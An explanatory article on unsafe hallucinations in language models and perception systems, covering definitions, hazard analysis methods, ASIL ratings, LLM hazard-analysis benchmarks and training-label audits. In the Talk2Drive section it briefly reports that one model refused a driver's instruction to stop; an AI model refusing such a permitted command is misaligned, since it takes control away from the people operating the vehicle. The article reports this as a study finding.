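# Reducing unsafe hallucinations in safety-relevant AI systems

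## What an unsafe hallucination is and where safeguards can act

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is a false output that a system presents as fact or as a genuine perception. The word has two main uses. A language model, which learns to produce text by predicting what comes next, hallucinates when it makes a plausible but untrue statement, such as giving a part number that no manufacturer issued. A perception system, the part of a machine that turns camera, radar or other sensor data into a description of its surroundings, hallucinates when it reports something that isn't there, such as a car on an empty road.

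Many hallucinations are harmless. A hallucination is unsafe if it could contribute to injury, death or serious damage when a person or machine acts on it. A safeguard is any measure that makes unsafe hallucinations rarer, catches them, or limits the harm they do. Safeguards can act as early as when developers choose the training data and as late as the last second before a machine moves.

### A disputed term

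The term "hallucination" originally had a positive sense in AI. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use to computer vision in 2000, when researchers deliberately generated extra pixels to make a low-resolution image more useful. Later work on image captioning and object detection used the term for an error, in which software detects objects that do not exist or puts them in the wrong place. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and found 333 that defined the term for language models, but no consistent definition among them. Even within machine translation, one group of researchers used it for text that was fluent but inadequate, and another for text that was abnormal and unrelated to the source.

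Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination". In a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* critique that the review discusses, Østergaard and colleagues objected that AI has no senses to be deceived and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness. The usual substitutes are "fabrication" and "confabulation", though "confabulation" is also a clinical term.

For anyone assessing a system, the more serious disagreement is over what to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on text hallucination from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that only a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt should count. Responses such as "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe" would go into a separate category, expressed uncertainty. Of the 24 first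 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should keep the two apart, and four said their own work had done so.

The rule matters because a technician has more reason to open the manual after reading "I am not sure" than after reading a confident error. If a developer gets a model to output "I am not sure" in half the cases where it used to invent an answer, its users are safer, but a count that labels both responses "incorrect" will show no improvement.

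Kim and colleagues then classify confident errors by asking the model the same question in about ten different wordings, without adding hints. If the model answers any of them correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. People make the same kind of mistake when they answer "two" to "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If the model gives a confident wrong answer to every wording, the error is a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but admits doubt at least once, the result counts as expressed uncertainty. Changing the prompt or the model's settings may fix a semantic illusion, whereas a confabulation probably requires outside information or retraining. The label depends on which wordings the tester tries. Trying more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a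 measured rate of confabulation is an upper bound.

In perception, the disagreement is about how broadly to define "hallucination". In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) borrow from psychology to define it as a perceptual experience that has no corresponding stimulus but that the rest of the vehicle processes as if it were real. Their example is a rear camera with an insect on its lens. The software stitched the camera's image into a 360-degree view in which a giant fly appeared to block the surroundings. Yet their six types of hallucination include not only phantom objects but also missed objects, blind regions, linear and angular drift in an object's reported position, and information that arrives late.

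The wide list is the better choice for safety work, although it doesn't fit the definition neatly, because a missed car is strictly the opposite of a phantom one. The control software receives a description of the whole scene, so leaving out a car amounts to falsely reporting a clear road. Late information likewise presents the scene of a moment ago as the current one.

### Why nothing looks wrong

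A language model builds an answer by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is, given everything so far, and adding one of the likelier ones. This process does not check whether the text is true. When the training text repeats a fact many times, the likely continuation is usually true. When the fact is rare, absent or wrong in the training text, the model still produces a likely continuation, which may be false. For example, part numbers have a familiar format, so the model produces a string in that format. True and false sentences come from the same process and have the same grammar and tone. As Kim and colleagues point out, current models are fluent by default, so fluency does not help distinguish good answers from bad.

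Perception systems have a similar weakness. A typical detector matches patterns in the sensor data against patterns from its training and writes the best match into a list of objects with their types and positions. The entry for a phantom car has the same fields as the entry for a real one, and the braking software may have no other information about the road. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each entry, but the same model produces that score, and it can be high for an object that is not there.

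Developers may never be able to remove hallucinations from language models, and some researchers regard them as inherent in the technology. Anyone who deploys such a model therefore has to plan for what happens after it produces a false output.

### What makes a hallucination unsafe

A language model that answers maintenance questions at a chemical plant might give 16 bar as the pressure limit of a valve whose real limit is 10 bar. A trainee who reads this answer during a quiz, with the answer sheet at hand, loses a mark. A technician who relies on it and pressurises the line to 16 bar may burst the line. The output is the same in both cases, but it is an unsafe hallucination only in the second.

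A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of safety. If 99% of the plant's answers are right, 100 a year are wrong, and it matters a great deal whether those 100 concern paint codes or relief valves. Nascimento and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual metrics for road vehicles, which average over all outputs, so the failures that cause crashes don't stand out.

What people or machines do with an output depends largely on the AI's role. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for language models in cars, which also apply in other industries. In a support role, the model does a job with no direct bearing on safety, such as recognising voice commands for the entertainment system, where a mistake might play the wrong song. In risk analysis, engineers use a model to help find hazards before the vehicle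 goes on the road. They have weeks to check its output, but if the output leads them to dismiss a real hazard, that hazard can end up in every vehicle they build.

The other two roles leave much less time to catch a false output. A model that gives real-time advice might explain to the people in a car why the automated driving system is turning. They can disbelieve the explanation if they have a few seconds and something to compare it with. In real-time control, a model turns the spoken command "turn right" into code that steers the vehicle, and the vehicle acts on a false output unless a safeguard blocks it first.

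These roles describe how a system is used, which can change over time. If an office adopts a chatbot to tidy up documents, the chatbot is in a support role, but it leaves that role when someone pastes in raw evidence and asks what it means.

### One decision, from input to action

Talk2Drive, an open-source system that Feakins and colleagues tested with four language models, shows how a spoken request becomes a control decision. A speech-recognition model, Whisper, transcribes the driver's words. A language model reads the transcript, together with written instructions for the driving scenario, and writes a short script that the computer runs to move the vehicle. If the driver asks to turn right at the next junction, Whisper could transcribe a word that the driver never spoke, or the language model could write a script for a side road that does not exist. Each later stage would take the error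 as its input.

A self-driving car follows a similar path. The perception system describes the scene, the control software plans a manoeuvre from that description, and the actuators turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

Choices about data are the earliest safeguard and the furthest removed from the model's output. Whoever trained the transcription and language models determined what those models tend to get right long before the driver got in the car. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has almost no say in this, a difficulty that Feakins and colleagues discuss at length. The carmaker can still choose the written instructions, any reference documents the model works from, and the examples used to test it.

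Simulated testing also comes before release, and it targets the points where one stage passes its output to the next. Testers can replace a correct transcript with a false one and see what the simulated vehicle does. Nascimento and colleagues alter the description of the scene that perception passes to control. They leave the sensors alone, so they can apply the same test to vehicles with quite different cameras and radars. Tests of this kind show what an error would lead to, but not how often it will occur on the road.

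Uncertainty monitoring acts while the system runs, after the language model writes a script and before the system executes it. The system computes an uncertainty score, meant to show how likely the output is to be wrong, and holds the script back if the score is too high. It might then ask the driver to repeat the command.

Human review comes last and takes one of two forms. With a person "in the loop", the system proposes an action and waits for approval, for example by showing a planned turn on a screen until the driver presses a button. With a person "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, for example by braking. If the person does nothing, only the on-the-loop system acts. Talk2Drive has no approval step between the script and the vehicle, so the driver has to notice a wrong turn and react in time to stop it. Nascimento and colleagues caution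 that such intervention often comes late and that vigilance fades. Requiring approval is the stronger safeguard in principle, but it slows every decision and protects nobody if the person approves without checking.

Safeguards against false outputs will not catch every dangerous output. In the Talk2Drive tests, one model refused an instruction to stop without stating anything false. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a conflict between the model's general training and the needs of the vehicle. They present it as proof that such failures exist but do not estimate how often they would occur in ordinary driving.

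### The Chinese ship report of 2026

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) based their account of the episode, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN, on four unnamed sources. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. One called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

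The error began when an analyst in a special operations command asked an AI chatbot a question, using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account that the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. This was a routine support task, but it made the claim look like the product of normal analysis.

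The analyst relied on the chatbot, and commanders relied on the analyst's report, which they treated as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it, may explain the analyst's lapse. It explains the commanders' reliance on the report less well, since they seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved. Humans were formally in the loop throughout and ordered every movement, but they based those orders on a report with no indication of where its central claim came from.

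Shortly before the planned boarding, officials went back to the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's role in it, and called off the operation, so the ship continued its voyage. These accounts mention no automatic safeguard, only people checking the evidence behind the summary. Some of CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common standard for catching them.

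CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the broadcaster did not specify where the ship was bound. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive identifies the chatbot, explains what prompted the second look, or reports whether the chatbot's original answer contained any hedge. If that answer included a "possibly" that was lost in the reformatting, it would count as expressed uncertainty under Kim and colleagues' strict definition, and the second use of AI would have introduced the hallucination.

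Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the reported failures. The claims currently depend on CNN's four sources.

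## Listing the dangerous false outputs and setting a limit for each

Before choosing safeguards, the people responsible for an AI system need to know which of its false outputs could hurt someone and how often they can tolerate each one. They find out through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. The method is decades older than today's AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it as the first step of a functional safety assessment. Engineers then rate each hazard, decide how to reduce it, and write requirements that the finished system must meet. If the analysis misses a hazard, no one writes a requirement or tests for it.

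### From output to limit

Analysts begin by listing everything the system may say or do. For the language model at the chemical plant, that includes pressure limits, part numbers, inspection intervals and the steps for isolating a pump before someone opens it. The list should cover answers to whatever technicians will ask, including questions the developers never meant the model to answer.

Next, the analysts work out how each output could be false. Process plants already have a method for this, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Imperial Chemical Industries developed in the 1960s. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) explains that a team from several disciplines divides the plant into sections called nodes. At each node, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities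 such as flow and pressure to describe possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow.

The guide words also work on statements. If a valve has a pressure limit of 10 bar, the model could leave the limit out ("no"), give 16 bar ("more") or 6 bar ("less"), or give the limit of a different valve ("other than"). "Reverse" suits instructions, such as one to open a valve that should stay shut. For a perception system, the six types of hallucination that Nascimento and colleagues list can be used in the same way.

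The third step is to trace what happens if someone acts on the false output. A limit of 16 bar may burst the line, while a limit of 6 bar may only slow production. Severity also depends on the setting. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not respond to a warning.

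Some engineers prefer to start from the decisions that control a system, using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The method grew out of the observation that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) attributes this observation to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. It fits hallucinations well, since a language model that writes a fluent falsehood hasn't broken down. For every control action, such as "apply the brakes", engineers using STPA consider what happens if the action is missing, is present when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

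Finally, the analysts assess how dangerous each type of false output is and set a tolerable rate for it. They should base that rate on how many injuries of this kind are tolerable and how many false outputs it would take to cause one. If they look at the model's test score first, they will be tempted to call whatever error rate the model has tolerable.

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Siddique points out that new kinds of failure may be discovered only through incidents, often years after the design is final. Lists also go out of date. The 2026 HAZOP review links the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, partly to too little reassessment of hazards as the plant changed. A company that rents its language model faces the same kind of change when the supplier updates the model.

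### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Engineers assign each hazardous event a class for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault could hurt them. Controllability is how well the driver or others at risk could still avoid the harm.

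| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Extremely unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High | (no such class) |

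A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers can get the same level by adding the class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total, or a zero in any class, gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a car slowing down at 40 km/h near a city junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The car suddenly produces unrequested drive force. Experts rated the exposure E4, because cars are often in such situations, and the severity S3. They rated the controllability only C1, because the car was already slowing and the driver had room to react. The three ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If the driver had no realistic chance to react, the controllability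 would be C3 and the level would be ASIL D.

An ASIL mainly determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the system. It does not set a tolerable rate for a hallucination, so analysts have to set that separately. Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the software errs. The standard attaches numerical failure targets to the higher levels, but those targets concern random hardware faults such as a failing chip. The standard also deals with malfunctions, whereas a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that work as built and still misjudge the scene. The three questions remain useful for deciding which hallucinations deserve the most effort.

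Controllability needs particular care with hallucinations, because the driver gets no warning of a phantom car until the vehicle brakes. At the chemical plant, controllability depends on whether the technician could notice that 16 bar is wrong before opening the supply.

### Why a benchmark's hallucination rate cannot be the target

Developers often test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report one overall hallucination rate. This rate makes a poor safety requirement in a contract because it mixes trivial errors with dangerous ones and can hide a complete failure in the one situation that matters. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) reports that every model tested reliably compared a single sensor reading with its safety limit, but the models consistently failed to give a precautionary warning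 when several readings were elevated together. These models would score very well on a benchmark made up mostly of single readings, even though an accident may start with several readings rising together.

The usual way of training models encourages this pattern because learning algorithms normally minimise the average error over all the training data. As the National Academies explain, they therefore tend to reduce mistakes on common cases even when this increases mistakes on rare ones. The error rate also changes when the mix of cases changes. A medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients may do worse at a hospital that treats mainly military veterans. Similarly, the mix of questions in a benchmark differs from the mix that a plant's technicians ask.

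The National Academies suggest dividing the system's work into scenarios and setting a maximum error rate for each, instead of a single rate overall. The scenarios where errors would do the most harm get the lowest limits, and developers can weight the training so that mistakes in those scenarios count for more.

### The maintenance-assistant example

Suppose the chemical plant's maintenance assistant answers 10,000 questions a year and 2% of its answers, or 200, are false. (All figures in this example are invented.) Most of the false answers concern matters such as paint codes, but one in 20 would be dangerous if a technician followed it. Without safeguards, the assistant therefore gives ten dangerous answers a year.

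The plant's managers decide to tolerate 0.1 dangerous false answers a year, or one every ten years. They choose this limit because it would mean roughly one injury a century if about one in ten of these answers injured somebody. To meet it, the safeguards must cut dangerous errors a hundredfold.

The managers then divide the 0.1 among the hazards on their list, giving the smallest share to the one most likely to kill.

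| What the assistant gives | Dangerous error | If a technician acts on it | Per year without safeguards | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure limit | Too high | The line bursts | 4 | 0.02 |
| Isolation steps | One step missing | The technician opens a pump under pressure | 3 | 0.01 |
| Seal material | Wrong for the chemical | The seal slowly leaks | 2 | 0.04 |
| Inspection interval | Too long | Corrosion goes unnoticed | 1 | 0.03 |
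| Total | | | 10 | 0.10 |

The hundredfold cut applies to errors overall. Errors in isolation steps must fall by a factor of 300, while those about seal materials need to fall only by a factor of 50.

Halving the model's false answers to 1% would still leave five dangerous ones a year, fifty times the limit. To meet the limit through accuracy alone, the model could give only two false answers in 10,000, assuming the same share of them were dangerous. A model that hallucinates less can also be more dangerous. If a rival model is wrong only 1% of the time but one in five of its errors is dangerous, it gives 20 dangerous answers a year, twice as many as the first model.

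The "one in 20" is the least certain number here. It comes from the hazard analysis, so it is only as reliable as that analysis's list of hazards.

### Can language models do the analysis?

Hazard analysis takes teams of specialists many hours, but language models can produce pages of plausible hazards in minutes. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim that AI cuts the work of safety certification by 60 to 80 percent. Using a model to list hazards puts it in the risk-analysis role that Feakins and colleagues describe.

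The most detailed test so far is SAFARI, which Wu and colleagues built from 3,000 anonymised cases that certified safety engineers had worked through in industrial workshops. Every case has the same malfunction, unwanted drive force or torque, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby people vary. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, showing them three solved examples each time. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability, which determined the ASIL.

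They scored the ratings by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). At ASIL B, for example, precision is the share of the model's "ASIL B" ratings that are correct, and recall is the share of true ASIL B cases that the model finds. A perfect model scores 1. If 70% of cases were QM and the rest were spread over three other levels, a program that always answered "QM" would be right 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.21.

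The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 for the ASIL and assigned the right level in 41.5% of cases. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a crude set of rules, such as choosing the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Of the three ratings, the models did worst on controllability. None scored above 0.216, compared with a best score of 0.514 for severity, and the crude rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations. In the junction case above, one model rated controllability C3 where the experts had rated it C1, which raised the ASIL from B to D. Wu and colleagues think the model based its rating on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the room to react.

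In their descriptions, the models almost always named the right people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for how well the event's causes and setting matched the experts' account. The answers typically left out context. For example, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while one model described a straight road and gave no distance. The comparison may be partly unfair, since the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it doesn't mention a slope.

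Macro-F1 counts all wrong ratings equally, although their consequences differ. Rating a B hazard as D wastes money on unnecessary precautions, while rating it QM removes the special precautions. The models gave a QM rating in 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, the share rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

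The same prompt improved some models' overall accuracy, raising one version of Qwen3.5 from 23.7% to 53.3%. Because QM dominates the data, a shift towards answering "QM" would explain both changes. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the prompt that dismisses more real hazards.

SAFARI covers a single malfunction, and stronger models have appeared since. Its answer key also depends partly on judgement. The two engineers who reviewed each case agreed only about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the differences. Even so, a model that misses two in five safety-relevant cases has an error rate on those cases far above the engineers' rate of disagreement. Writing the rating rules into the prompt may help, and researchers have tried this for industrial machinery.

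### Time saved and hazards missed

Studies of HAZOP show the same gap between plausible text and sound analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. The models presumably used the right vocabulary without getting the causes and effects right. Most of the safeguards they suggested were procedures, which tend to be weaker than equipment such as relief valves because they depend on people following them. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

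Results for other methods of hazard analysis are similarly mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA on their own and found that neither reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier output. Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Dokas later compared several models in *From hallucinations to hazards*, published in Safety Science. Siddique reports in one sentence that performance varied significantly between categories of hazard, but that sentence names a different author and only its reference points to Dokas. If that summary is right, a model that does well on one category may still be unreliable on another, so a team would have to check each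 category separately.

*Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, a study of STPA on an emergency braking system and an electricity management system, also finds ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention. However, it concludes that a carefully designed collaboration between humans and ChatGPT could outperform human experts.

In the STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, ordinary code creates an empty entry for every combination of control action and type of error. The model must fill each entry or justify leaving it out, so it can't skip one without explanation. The code also searches the result for vague wording and unverified standards, since such tools sometimes cite standards that do not exist. But the model writes the list of control actions, and if it omits one, the code creates no entries for it and the analysis still looks complete.

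Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a way to reduce that risk. Its tool drafts a description of what the system should do, and an engineer corrects the draft before the tool proposes hazards. The engineer reviews these hazards before the tool rates them. Fraunhofer IKS gives no figures for how many hazards this procedure catches.

Language models can save drafting time at little cost. Liang and Sin, in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, as a first draft for experts. In Lee and colleagues' test, the cheapest model cost about one US cent per worksheet. But if an expert needs three minutes to check each row, reviewing 200 rows takes ten hours. At the validity rates Lee and colleagues found, the expert would spend most of that time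 on rows they end up rejecting.

Missing hazards are harder for reviewers to notice than false rows, because engineers who start from an AI draft tend to look mainly at what it contains. Researchers have also measured omissions less thoroughly than errors. SAFARI, for example, gives the models the malfunction, so it does not test whether they can identify it themselves. For now, it is safer for the experts to write their own list first and then ask a model what they have missed. Rejecting a useless suggestion takes a few minutes, while a good one adds a hazard that the team would have overlooked. People should still assign the ratings, and they should check controllability and anything a model has rated QM most carefully.

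Omitting a single hazard can put the maintenance assistant far over the tolerated total. Suppose the plant's engineers start from an AI draft that leaves out isolation steps, and nobody notices. They design safeguards for the other three hazards and meet all three limits, which together allow 0.09 dangerous answers a year. The assistant still gives three dangerous answers a year about isolation steps, unless one of those safeguards also catches them. The total is then 3.09 a year, about 31 times what the managers agreed to tolerate, even though every figure in the plant's records is within its limit.

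## Choosing and checking the training data

According to the National Academies, the training examples act as the specification for a model that learns from them, whereas ordinary software has a written specification that reviewers can check it against. If no training image shows a certain kind of pedestrian, the model's specification is missing a requirement. The data team can use the hazard list to identify which of these gaps could lead to an injury.

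### What an assessor can check

"High-quality data" is too vague to test, but an assessor can test five narrower requirements.

| Requirement | Check for a pedestrian detector | Check for the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Experts relabel a random sample of images and count the differences | An engineer compares sampled answers with the datasheets |
| Coverage | Count the images for each mix of light, weather and road type | Count the examples for each type of valve, pump and seal on site |
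| Enough rare cases | Count people in wheelchairs or lying in the road | Count the examples of unusual isolation procedures |
| Known origin | Trace each image to a camera, place and date | Trace each answer to a document and its issuer |
| Currency | Look for vehicle types that appeared after collection | Compare each document's revision number with the latest one |

Careless annotators cause only some annotation errors. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) sorts practitioners' errors into problems of completeness, accuracy and consistency. It also attributes errors to unsynchronized sensors and to teams that never feed corrections back, so the same mistakes recur in the next batch.

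Coverage is harder to judge for text than for images, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model was trained on. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of models that suggest Western foods and names even when the request is in Arabic. A maintenance assistant with a similar bias might quote an American pressure code to a technician in Germany.

### From operating conditions to a data specification

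The National Academies start from the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The scenarios with their own error limits, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, should together cover this domain. For every scenario and learned component, designers state how much training data the component needs and how those data must vary, for example in weather, parked vehicles and passers-by.

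Designers need to collect some data before they can estimate these amounts. A first round of collection shows how much the scenes differ, how noisy the sensors are and how often annotators make mistakes. The designers then train the model on increasingly large portions of this data and plot accuracy against the amount of data. They extend this learning curve to estimate how much data a target accuracy would require.

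The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians at night after training on 10,000 labelled examples, and its miss rate halves each time the data quadruple. Reaching 0.5% takes three halvings and therefore 64 times the data, or 640,000 examples. At four minutes each, labelling them would take about 43,000 hours. The designers might instead settle for 2%, which needs only 40,000 examples, and spend the money saved on a second sensor.

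Engineers need to check combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately, because a model can learn an accidental link between them. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Its training data needed dogs in snow and bears on grass, which a specification requiring only "enough bears" and "enough snow" would not have guaranteed. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background of an image and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

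The specification also has to cover data that the main model never trains on. A component that recognises when the vehicle has left its operational domain needs examples from all around the edge of that domain, such as light fog for a car restricted to clear weather. A separate team should write its own requirements for the test data and collect the data itself. If several independent teams ask for much the same data, the National Academies take this as a sign that the requirements are sound, although teams with the same training may also overlook the same things.

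A model can perform much worse in conditions missing from its training data. The National Academies describe a robot that became drastically less successful at grasping objects when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. Sathyam and Li (2025) write in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* that detectors built for a single task frequently degrade on rare but safety-critical events. The size of the drop depends on the system, so a developer has to measure it for each scenario.

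### Auditing the labels

The simplest audit is to draw images at random, have experts mark every visible object and count how many the original annotators missed. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this for four datasets commonly used to train and compare detectors, checking 500 or 600 images from each. The original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes.

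The audit counted objects as missing from KITTI even when they were in regions that the annotators had deliberately left unlabelled and marked "don't care". Most of the other missing objects were small, distant or half-hidden. When Penquitt and colleagues considered only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to annotators, missing boxes fell to 2.4% of KITTI's original labels. Under the same restriction, badly placed boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets. An auditor therefore has to decide what size of object matters for the hazard before quoting an error rate.

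An earlier audit, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), looked only at pedestrians in KITTI. In 1,497 images with 896 labelled pedestrians, it found 206 more whose labels were missing or badly placed. That is about 18% of the combined total, excluding "don't care" regions, people under 25 pixels tall and doubtful cases. Including these raises the share to 49%.

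Human checkers have biases too. In the 2026 work, annotators who saw a suggested class for a kitchen object chose that class 16.8 percentage points more often than annotators who saw no suggestion. An auditor should therefore hide the existing label from checkers and ask them what the object is.

Experts can't re-examine every image in a large dataset, so developers use software to choose which labels to check. The software compares a detector's output with the labels and flags disagreements. Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* by inserting errors into 10% of the boxes in four weed-detection datasets. The method identified 89% to 93% of the boxes they had removed.

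Results are much worse on errors that people really made. Of 330 real pedestrian errors in KITTI, one detector in the earlier audit by Penquitt and colleagues found at most 186 and another at most 260. When the count included smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. In the 2026 comparison on COCO, the best method found 51% of the errors, and only 38% of its flags were correct. It simply ranked the disagreements by the detector's confidence, yet it beat three specialised tools. Inserted errors affect easy and hard objects alike, whereas annotators tend to miss the small and half-hidden objects that detectors also miss.

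Letting the software correct the labels by itself is riskier still. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, the software deletes an annotator's box as spurious if the detector finds nothing there. The loss may be tolerable in a weed dataset, but in a pedestrian dataset this rule could remove the labels for people the detector already fails to detect, and retraining would then reinforce the failure. To prevent this, a person should decide whether each box is deleted.

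Checking labels carefully takes time. In the full procedure for KITTI pedestrians, paid crowd-workers spent about 104 seconds drawing each box and another 125 seconds confirming what was in it, nearly four minutes in total. A faster version, in which eleven people answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", cut the confirmation to 38 seconds. But it introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

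Those times are for simple questions that almost anyone can answer. Few people can check whether a seal material suits a particular acid. If an engineer costs $80 an hour and needs five minutes per item, having two engineers check 2,000 items independently takes 333 hours and costs about $27,000. (The wage and the times are invented, but the sum shows why teams should spend expert time on the hazards with the lowest limits.)

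### What label errors do to a detector

Training penalises a detector for reporting an object where the labels show none, even when the object is a real pedestrian that an annotator overlooked. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes the resulting conflict, in which training on labelled pedestrians makes the network more likely to detect people and training on unlabelled ones makes it less likely to. Missing labels therefore tend to make the detector miss objects, while spurious labels should make it report objects that aren't there.

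The damage from missing labels may not show up in the usual score, mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the labelled objects and reports fewer false ones. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) removed 30% of the labels in Pascal VOC at random and trained a detector on the rest. The detector's mean average precision hardly changed under the usual standard for matching boxes, but its confidence scores shifted. A vehicle that ignores every detection below a fixed confidence could therefore start to miss objects that the detector had found, unless engineers reset the threshold for each class.

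Correcting labels can help considerably. Yu and colleagues retrained the same small detector on cleaned data and report gains of 5% to 25% in mean average precision. They had inserted errors to test the cleaning, so a team starting from ordinary labels may not reach the upper end of that range. Mean average precision also combines missed and false detections, so readers can't tell from the gain which of the two fell.

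Label errors also distort testing. Penquitt and colleagues scored the same detectors against the old and new labels without retraining them. On KITTI, the detector YOLOv8-L fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100, because it had learned from the original labels and missed many of the objects that the new ones included. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its "false" detections were real objects that nobody had labelled. A developer who tests against incomplete labels would count those objects as hallucinations, and could make the system more dangerous by training it to ignore them.

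### Rare events and synthetic data

If a dangerous situation appears in one image out of 10,000, a random collection of 100,000 images contains about ten examples. Doubling the collection adds only about ten more. Developers can search their recordings for such situations or stage them on a test track, but they can't stage a child running in front of a truck. So they generate synthetic data, either with a simulator or with a model that produces images from a description.

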